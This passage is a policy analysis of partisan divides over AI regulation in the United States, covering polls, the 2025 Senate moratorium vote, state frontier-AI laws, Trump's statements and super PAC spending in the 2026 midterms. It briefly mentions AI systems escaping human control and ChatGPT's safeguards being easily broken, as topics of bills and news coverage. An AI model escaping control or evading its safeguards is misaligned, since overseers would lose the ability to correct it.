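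In two polls, most respondents put careful AI development ahead of competition with other countries. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans said safe and responsible development was more important, while 23 percent gave priority to keeping the United States ahead. In the same poll, 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. A Fox News poll in December 2025 had found a similar balance, with 8 in 10 voters favoring a careful approach and 2 in 10 favoring moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Fox News Poll*, 2025).

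In September, Politico asked a harder question, whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind in order to reduce the risk from AI. This time the public was split, and Trump's voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first. People can say that safety matters more than winning without accepting that they might lose, but Politico asked them to accept that possibility.

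In the AP-NORC poll, too, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China highly important. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of adults would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," but its question did not mention China. Many people seem willing to accept slower development until they consider that another country might overtake the United States, a concern more common among Republicans.

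### Which party voters trust on AI

Neither party clearly owns AI as an issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times and Siena poll in September 2026 found Republicans narrowly ahead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats "a significant advantage." At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats 13 points ahead.

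The next table compares several polls, including an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters. Only 26 percent of those voters viewed AI favorably, according to The Washington Times (2026). The table's last column covers everyone who did not choose one party over the other.

| Poll | Date | Republicans better (%) | Democrats better (%) | Chose neither party (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | September 24–28, 2026 | About 20 | About 20 | Nearly 60 |
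| Quinnipiac University | Published September 29, 2026 | 29 | 42 | 29 |
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild | Published September 15, 2026 | 42 | 40 | 18 |
| Fox News | April 17–20, 2026 | 46 | 51 | 3 |
| NBC News | February 27–March 3, 2026 | 20 | 19 | 61 |

The AP-NORC figures for each party are approximate, because the Associated Press said only that the remaining respondents were split between the two.

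Support for each party depends largely on whether a poll gives people an easy way to choose neither. Almost everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party. NBC News offered other answers, and 33 percent said neither party was good at dealing with AI, while 24 percent said the two were about the same.

This does not fully explain the disagreement in September. Democrats had about the same share in the New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls, but the Republican share was 13 points lower in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's respondents were not more Democratic on every issue, since they gave Democrats smaller leads on the economy (6 points, compared with 7 in the New York Times/Siena poll) and immigration (3 points, compared with 7).

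Trump's remarks could have reduced support for Republicans on AI, because the New York Times/Siena interviews must have taken place before or during them. Rasmussen's poll, conducted afterward on September 16, 17 and 20, also favored Democrats. This explanation is reasonable, but the pollsters also worded their questions differently. The New York Times/Siena poll asked whom voters trusted, while Quinnipiac asked who would do a better job.

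The AP-NORC poll suggests that any Democratic lead is shallow. Only about half of Democrats said their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and about half of Republicans said the same of theirs. Roughly 3 in 10 in each group trusted neither party. Quinnipiac found that 16 percent of voters had no opinion on which party was better on AI, compared with 4 to 6 percent on the six other issues it asked about.

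### Agreement or weakly held views?

Small partisan gaps could mean that Republicans and Democrats agree about AI, or that most of them have not thought much about it. Good evidence shows that AI is a low priority for most voters. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but still left AI out of their top two.

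After the November election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in post-election polling AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. Five weeks earlier, Quinnipiac had reported that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. Both can be true, because voters can prefer a candidate's position on AI but decide their vote on other issues. Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centers, alongside health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

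People can have consistent opinions on an issue even when it has low salience. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66 to 21 percent. Support for a ban depended on the alternative, but the answers form a sensible ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Voters who were guessing would probably not have produced such large and consistent majorities.

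People's opinions on AI face a harder test when their party's leader disagrees. The *Trump and AI* results show that 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president in mid-September, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI. Just 18 percent disapproved, and the other 42 percent were unsure. Nearly three-quarters of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but more of them thought Trump prioritized innovation (42 percent) than safety (28 percent).

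Republicans' support for regulation has held so far, since most of them still wanted stricter rules in October. Their sense of urgency may have weakened, if the share who think AI is moving too fast has really fallen. Matt Levendusky, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who commented on the Annenberg survey, thought the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do." The many Republicans who were unsure about Trump's record on AI are the most likely to follow a clear signal from their party, and in September they could still have moved in either direction.

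## AI votes in Congress and the states

On July 1, 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The only senator who voted to keep it was Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. That means 52 of 53 Republicans (98 percent) and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted the same way:

party difference = | 98% − 100% | = 2 points

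The AI vote came after a long dispute, as did the unanimous House vote in 2023 to declassify intelligence on COVID-19, but the AI dispute was mostly among Republicans.

### How the moratorium failed

The House version of the bill would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. These included laws on sexually explicit and political deepfakes, according to Duffy's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*. Only Republicans voted for the House bill in May, but it ran to more than 1,000 pages and also covered taxes, health care and immigration. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

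A Senate rule keeps policies that have little to do with the budget out of bills like this one. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States would have to pause their AI laws to remain eligible for additional federal broadband money, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues put the sum at $500 million in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

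The moratorium was the top priority in the bill for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, legislators from all 50 states and 17 of the 27 Republican governors.

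Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some of those laws. News of the deal came out on June 30. By the end of that day, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and was sponsoring an amendment with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, to delete the moratorium. The Senate voted at about 4:30 the next morning, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), a timeline from the privacy group EPIC.

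### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. Once his deal with Blackburn had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters were going to lose, and they had little reason to vote for an unpopular position. The final count is therefore a poor measure of how many senators had wanted a moratorium the day before.

Some senators who voted to delete the AI moratorium objected mainly to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own. Blackburn did not oppose preemption itself, but she said in a statement published by the Daily Caller News Foundation that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress had passed laws to override them. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell also looked forward to a federal framework, though she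 praised what states had already done about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

As her examples suggest, senators were mostly defending consumer and child protection laws. Hardly any state law then in force dealt with a loss of control over AI, and a senator could vote to save a deepfake law while thinking that talk of AI catastrophe was nonsense.

The opposition before the vote is better evidence of agreement between the parties. The 17 Republican governors opposed a provision that their own party's White House wanted, while it still had a good chance of becoming law. Public opinion may have made that easier. In a poll that Eichen and colleagues ran in April 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats supported strict regulation of AI. The researchers describe the parties as being of one mind, which overstates the agreement given the 12-point gap, but party made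 no significant difference once they accounted for ideology, age and other characteristics.

### Preemption after the vote

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on preemption. That fall, House Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

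Trump then acted alone. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. An order cannot cancel a state law, so this one worked indirectly:

1. The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department would list the laws it found most burdensome, and states that had them could lose some broadband money.
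3. White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress to override state laws, leaving some kinds alone, including those on child safety.

The second step revived Cruz's idea without a vote in Congress, and the exemption in the third step addressed one of Blackburn's objections. In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations for a federal law.

Democrats have supported preemption too, as in the 2016 compromise on food labels. California's Democratic legislature used it in SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI, which overrides city and county rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

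### Federal bills on AI risk

Two bipartisan Senate bills dealt directly with severe harm from advanced AI. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee the most powerful models and reduce the risk of someone using them to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its four cosponsors included two Democrats, Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. The bill expired within weeks, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

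In September 2025, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would go further than Romney's bill. The Energy Department would run a program to test advanced systems for dangers including escape from human control. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their models on request, and could not release a model without complying. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would also use the results to propose a permanent system of federal oversight.

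Both bills easily pass Harbridge's 20 percent test for bipartisanship, while the early bills on gain-of-function research had no Democratic cosponsors. But two bills with five cosponsors between them are a small sample. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the risks of frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in all three.

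The table gives the main votes. The tallies for California come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), those for New York from PRIA's *New York S 6953*, and those for Illinois from Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Where a tally does not identify parties, the number of seats each party held still limits how much the parties could have differed in their votes.

| Vote | Result | Party difference |
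|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, Senate, first version, May 2025 | 37–0 | 0 points |
| California SB 53, Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7 | 64 points |
| California SB 53, Senate, final version, September 2025 | 29–8 | At least 80 points if all eight opponents were Republicans |
| New York RAISE Act, Senate, June 2025 | 58–1 | At most 6 points |
| Illinois SB 315, Senate, May 2026 | 52–5 | At most 29 points |
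| Illinois SB 315, House, May 2026 | 110–0 | 0 points |

#### California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had written an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in 2024. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said its rules had to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

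Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version without opposition. Over the summer Wiener added safety requirements for developers, following the advice of a group Newsom had convened. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) still called the result "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed bill. One draft required independent audits from 2030, but the final version did not.

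SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office collects reports of serious safety incidents, and developers may not punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The attorney general can seek civil penalties. Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, and presented it as protecting the public while supporting innovation, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

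Nobody opposed SB 53 in its first seven recorded votes, but by September most Republicans no longer supported it. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) does not list parties, but matching names to parties shows that 55 Democrats and 4 Republicans voted for the bill and 7 Republicans voted against it. Among members who voted, all Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans were in favor.

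Another 9 Republicans and 5 Democrats did not vote. A bill needs a majority of all 80 members to pass the California Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Counting every member, 92 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans supported SB 53, a difference of 72 points. But members can also abstain to avoid taking a side, and more Republicans abstained than opposed the bill. On the same day, all 20 Republicans voted against a transportation bill by the same author. Diane Dixon, the senior Republican on the privacy committee, supported SB 53 in committee and on the floor.

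Republicans in the California State Senate did not object to every AI bill. The chamber reports that it passed one, SB 11, by 37 votes to none in its final session.

#### New York

The RAISE Act passed the New York Senate in June 2025, while Congress was still considering the moratorium. Two of its 16 Senate cosponsors (12.5 percent), Anthony Palumbo and George Borrello, were Republicans. That share is below Harbridge's threshold, yet at most one Republican voted against the bill. As with the bills on virus research, sponsorship poorly predicted members' votes.

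The version they voted on was stricter than SB 53. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, and required them to write a safety plan and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) describes. Critical harm meant injury to at least 100 people or about $1 billion in damage. A developer's first violation could cost it as much as $10 million, and the maximum fine tripled to $30 million after that.

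Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it on December 19, eight days after Trump's order, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the amended law, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law keeps the 72-hour deadline, but the maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million. The 58 to 1 vote is therefore evidence of support for a tougher law than the one New York adopted.

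#### Illinois

Illinois modeled SB 315 on the other two laws but added a yearly audit by an independent firm. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require one. Developers must also publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and update them every year. The whistleblower protections take effect in January 2027, and the plan and audit requirements follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

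No House member opposed the bill, which Duball and White (2026) said in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* might be the most stringent state law of its kind. Support from industry may be part of the reason. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that lobbyists had urged legislators to help create a "de facto" national standard. Companies that must already obey similar laws in California and New York benefit when a third state copies those laws, because a very different law would be harder to follow. Republicans could therefore vote for the bill without opposing the companies it regulated.

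#### Why was California different?

The strength of the laws cannot explain why California's Republicans were less supportive. SB 53 divided the parties most, though it was the mildest of the three in some important ways: it did not require audits or ban the release of dangerous models. Timing does not explain it either. New York's senators voted before California's, and Illinois's voted five months after Trump's order, when Republicans had more reason to know that the White House disapproved of such laws.

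A better explanation may be that many leading AI companies are based in California, so a vote there more obviously concerns a major local industry. The state had also just been through a loud fight over SB 1047. This is a guess, and three states are too few to test it. In all three, Democrats could have passed the bill without any Republican votes, so Republicans could vote either way without affecting the outcome.

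### Utah and Florida

Some Republicans have tried to pass AI laws in states their own party controls. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill in 2026 that resembled California's. It would have required frontier model developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have protected whistleblowers. In February the White House told Republican leaders in the state senate that it opposed the bill and did not think amendments could fix it. The bill did not become law.

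Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed an "AI bill of rights" in December 2025. It dealt mainly with privacy, the use of people's likenesses and parents' control over children's use of chatbots, so it has less to do with AI risk than Fiefia's bill. The Florida Senate passed a version by a wide margin, but the House, also controlled by Republicans, did not take it up in its regular session. House Speaker Daniel Perez preferred to leave AI regulation to the federal government, as Trump had asked.

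The White House's objections to the Utah bill are the clearest example in any legislature of a party cue against AI safety rules. The White House aimed them at Republicans before most Republican legislators anywhere had voted on such rules. But neither state's outcome shows how much the cue mattered, because many bills fail without opposition from Washington.

### Between the parties or within them?

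Elected Republicans were once much less willing than Democrats to regulate AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports a survey of county, city and township officials run in spring 2022 and again in spring 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Each round received just over 500 responses.

| AI should be regulated by the government | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Partisan gap |
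|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 43 | 75 | −32 |
| 2023 | 68 | 84 | −16 |

The gap halved because Republicans' support rose by 25 points and Democrats' by 9. If about 200 officials from each party responded each time, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be roughly 14 points, so the narrowing is probably real but could be much smaller than 16 points. The agree-or-disagree wording may have inflated support. Officials who agree that government should regulate AI are also not committed to any particular law.

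Local officials in both parties had similar expectations of what AI would do, but Democrats were more supportive of most policies to deal with it, roughly the reverse of the pattern on virus research. The parties could therefore begin to split over what the government should do about AI, even if they keep the same fears.

So far, the sharpest conflicts over AI laws have been within the parties. Among Republicans, Blackburn and 17 governors opposed a moratorium that Cruz and the White House wanted, and the president resisted Fiefia's bill. Democrats have disagreed too, though less openly. Newsom vetoed a bill passed by a Democratic legislature, and Hochul insisted on changes to another. Democratic legislators have generally wanted stricter rules than Democratic governors would accept, whereas Republicans disagree about whether states should regulate AI at all.

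The California votes are the main exception, and they show that the parties can split over AI risk even when the law is mild. The results also follow party lines more closely than the arguments do. Republicans in New York and Illinois voted for strict safety bills, but every state that has passed a law on frontier models is run by Democrats, and the comparable bill in a Republican state failed. In a future attempt at preemption, Republicans in Washington would therefore be overriding laws that exist only in Democratic states, so Republicans elsewhere would have less reason to object than they had in 2025.

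## What party leaders, campaigns and partisan media say about AI

In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Republican legislators that it opposed their frontier AI bill, but few voters probably noticed. President Trump gave Republicans a much more public cue that September, when he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. But within two months he also signed a safety agreement with AI companies and said he did not mind guardrails. Meanwhile, Democratic campaigns across the country were attacking technology companies, mostly over data centers and the cost of living.

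### Trump's statements from September to November

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed. Trump's first response was fairly mild. According to *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026), he played down the risks and rejected a slowdown but left room for guardrails.

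Trump was much harsher in a series of social media posts on September 14. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He called the opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also compared fears of AI to warnings about climate change.

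The climate comparison may have been the clearest cue in the posts, because most Republicans already knew their party's position on climate change. The remark about a strong president instead implied that AI needs some control and that the right person was providing it. A Republican who accepted that argument might want formal rules again under a Democrat.

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering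 whether to make the commitments binding. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported a rapid expansion of data centers (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

On October 4, Trump announced a government task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. On November 9, six days after Republicans lost both houses of Congress, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Ten days later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg. In early December, the task force gave the six companies until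 the end of the month to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

Trump consistently opposed slowing AI down and preferred voluntary commitments to strict rules, but he went from calling the danger of AI a hoax to saying that someone had to manage it. Republicans therefore had a clearer cue to oppose a slowdown than to dismiss the risk. That would fit the polls, in which they seemed less likely after September to think AI was moving too fast, although most still wanted stricter regulation.

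### Republicans who favor limits

Amodei had proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. In November, David Sacks, a Trump adviser, made a different argument, calling the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported. The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Critics who use it usually argue that complicated rules favor large companies because smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

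Trump had said nearly the opposite. In September he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Strict rules might ruin an AI company or protect it from competition, but probably not both. Still, both arguments give voters who are looking for cues a reason to distrust AI executives who ask for regulation.

Neither argument persuaded every Republican. In May, Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "are not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome." Florida Governor Ron DeSantis opposed Trump's attempts to override state AI laws. Senator Josh Hawley had sponsored a bill to test advanced AI systems for dangers including escape from human control.

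Some conservative media figures went further than Hawley. In October 2025, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden, signed too. Republicans who follow both Bannon and Trump have received opposite cues on AI risk.

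These Republicans do not all want the same limits. DeSantis focused on children and privacy, while the statement Bannon signed was about AI that humans could not control. They agree mostly in distrusting large technology companies, as many Democrats do.

### Democrats and the industry

Democratic leaders differ mainly over how strict AI rules should be. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with Democrats, is near the strict end and called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centers. Democrats near the other end want rules but also want AI investment. They include Gavin Newsom, who vetoed one AI safety bill and signed a milder one.

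Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has treated AI as both a bipartisan and a partisan issue. She worked with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would regulate advanced AI and override some state laws. After the election, Trahan (2026) claimed the issue for her party in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, arguing that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. But the same series included a piece by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, headlined "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely," so both parties were offering voters safety, at least in their headlines.

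Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of new data centers as the election approached. Shapiro won and Abbott lost. Mills reported from a post-election webinar that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, took the governors' shift as a sign of public resistance, although he had not seen either governor's private polling. Mamo thought a national ban was a bad idea because some places wanted the jobs.

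### Technology companies in campaign ads

Democratic candidates talked about technology companies much more than Republicans did. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) searched television and radio captions and online ad libraries from July 1 to October 30. It found "tech accountability" messages from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns in 136 races for Congress and governor. These totals imply that both sides used such messages in 17 races, assuming each race had one campaign per party.

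The group counted only two ads by Democrats and their allies that mentioned "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024. In 2026 they ran such ads in 86 percent of the closest Senate races and in all of the closest races for governor. Many of the ads blamed data centers for higher bills or accused Republicans of doing favors for technology donors. Mary Peltola, the Democratic Senate candidate in Alaska, for example, blamed Big Tech's data centers for residents' rising costs.

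The count is better evidence of a cue about technology companies than about AI risk. The search terms included "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," but not extinction or loss of control. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers, but the totals count them together with candidates who talked about electricity bills. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and called the coming Democratic win "our victory," so it had a reason to use a broad definition. Still, the choice of search terms cannot easily explain a ratio of more than four to one.

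### Super PACs in both parties' races

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, fought over AI regulation in the midterms. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light regulation, with one national law overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
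| Donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million), among others |
| Democratic primary in New York's 12th district | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the money not go toward elections.

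Both networks have separate arms for Republicans and Democrats. Together they spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker Stan cites. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said in the webinar Mills covered that the industry would "play both sides of the aisle." A company that backs candidates in both parties has little interest in making AI a partisan issue, since it would then lose access whenever the party opposed to it won.

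The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary. Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's RAISE Act, and Public First backed him. Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, or 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. (Stan's later figures add up to about $23 million.) Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Because Lasher did not offer lighter regulation, his win is little evidence of whether Democratic voters wanted it.

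Spending fell sharply after the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. A lack of money does not explain the drop, since Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million in the bank, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

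It could also have been a deliberate strategy. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spreads fairly small sums across races that its preferred candidates are almost certain to win, which rewards allies and produces an impressive record. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, so its candidates' win rate would be a poor measure of its influence.

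It spent heavily on only one close race, the Senate race in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline."

Observers disagree about how the other network did. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that groups favoring AI safety "won big." But Stan, citing a tally by Fortune, reports that most Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. Both can be true if the safety groups' winning candidates were mainly Democrats. Democrats took both houses by wide margins, so a candidate's party probably mattered more than their AI donors.

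### Did AI decide votes?

Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan concluded much the same from his post-election survey, in which AI ranked last among voters' reasons for their choice. By contrast, The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centers helped shape key races.

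EPIC's headline *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026) seems to contradict Buchanan's figure of 1 percent. The two numbers would be compatible if one question asked for a voter's main reason and the other asked whether AI mattered at all. For example, someone who voted mainly because of prices could also have cited AI because they blamed a data center for part of their electric bill.

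The campaign ads cannot show whether attacks on Big Tech won votes. Measuring that would require comparing Democrats who used the attacks with similar Democrats who did not, but almost every Democrat in a very close race for governor or the Senate used them, leaving few for comparison. A national swing that large would also probably have helped both groups.

*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) distinguishes AI's role in the election and in voters' decisions from the effect of the results on AI policy. That effect could be large even if AI decided few votes. Hashim expects the new Congress to consider a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act and thinks heavy losses will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump. If Republicans do defy him, their voters will hear even less consistent cues than they did in the fall.

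### Party labels on companies

An AI company can become associated with a party through the answers its products give, the politicians its executives support or the way a government treats it. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerned those answers. It required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality," and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that could distort a model's answers. The order encouraged Republicans to suspect AI of liberal bias, though it did not name a company or address loss of control of AI. It also imposed a federal condition on AI, so it did not encourage Republicans to oppose every kind of AI rule.

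Anthropic has had the most direct conflict with the administration. After the company refused to lift its limits on military use, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 an appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Trump also singled out Anthropic in his September posts, saying his administration had stopped it "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

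This looks like the beginning of a party label, but Anthropic signed Trump's accord along with its competitors four days after the appeals court's ruling. The public had not split by party either. Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic differed by only one point in the 2026 reputation survey, though that survey came before Trump's September posts.

The companies' positions on AI risk also don't line up neatly with party. Elon Musk spent heavily to elect Republicans in 2026, yet ABC News lists him with Amodei and Altman among the technology leaders who wanted more government oversight of AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sided with Trump, agreeing that people were too alarmed during a phone call that Huang put on speaker in the middle of a podcast interview. Democratic ads left out these differences and linked the whole industry to Republicans. One in Nevada tied the Republican governor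 to Musk, and one in North Carolina attacked a House candidate for accepting help from an AI super PAC.

### Left- and right-leaning news coverage

Before Trump's return to office, right-leaning news sites gave at least as much attention to some dangers of AI as left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied 7,893 articles published by 69 U.S. outlets between January 2022 and October 2024. It took each outlet's political leaning from the website Media Bias Fact Check and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories. The model's sorting closely matched human judgments, scoring 0.90 where 1 is perfect.

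The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article could mention several.

| Risk | Left-leaning outlets (%) | Right-leaning outlets (%) | Right minus left (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9 | 36.1 | +11.2 |
| Malicious use | 36.2 | 43.1 | +6.9 |
| Misinformation | 21.6 | 20.8 | −0.8 |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7 | 25.7 | −11.0 |

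Outlets on both sides worried that their opponents would misuse AI. Right-leaning outlets wrote about efforts to "make AI woke" and about Google's Gemini depicting the founding fathers as people of color, which Trump's 2025 order also used as an example. Left-leaning outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories and about facial recognition leading to a wrongful arrest. The large gap on discrimination therefore doesn't mean that conservatives were more concerned about racial bias against minorities.

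In the category closest to AI risk, which covers the safety and failures of AI systems, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliability, such as how easily ChatGPT's safeguards could be broken. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might wipe out humanity or escape human control. These descriptions rest on selected examples, not a count of each type of article. But they suggest that conservative readers had heard warnings about extinction well before their president called such warnings a hoax.

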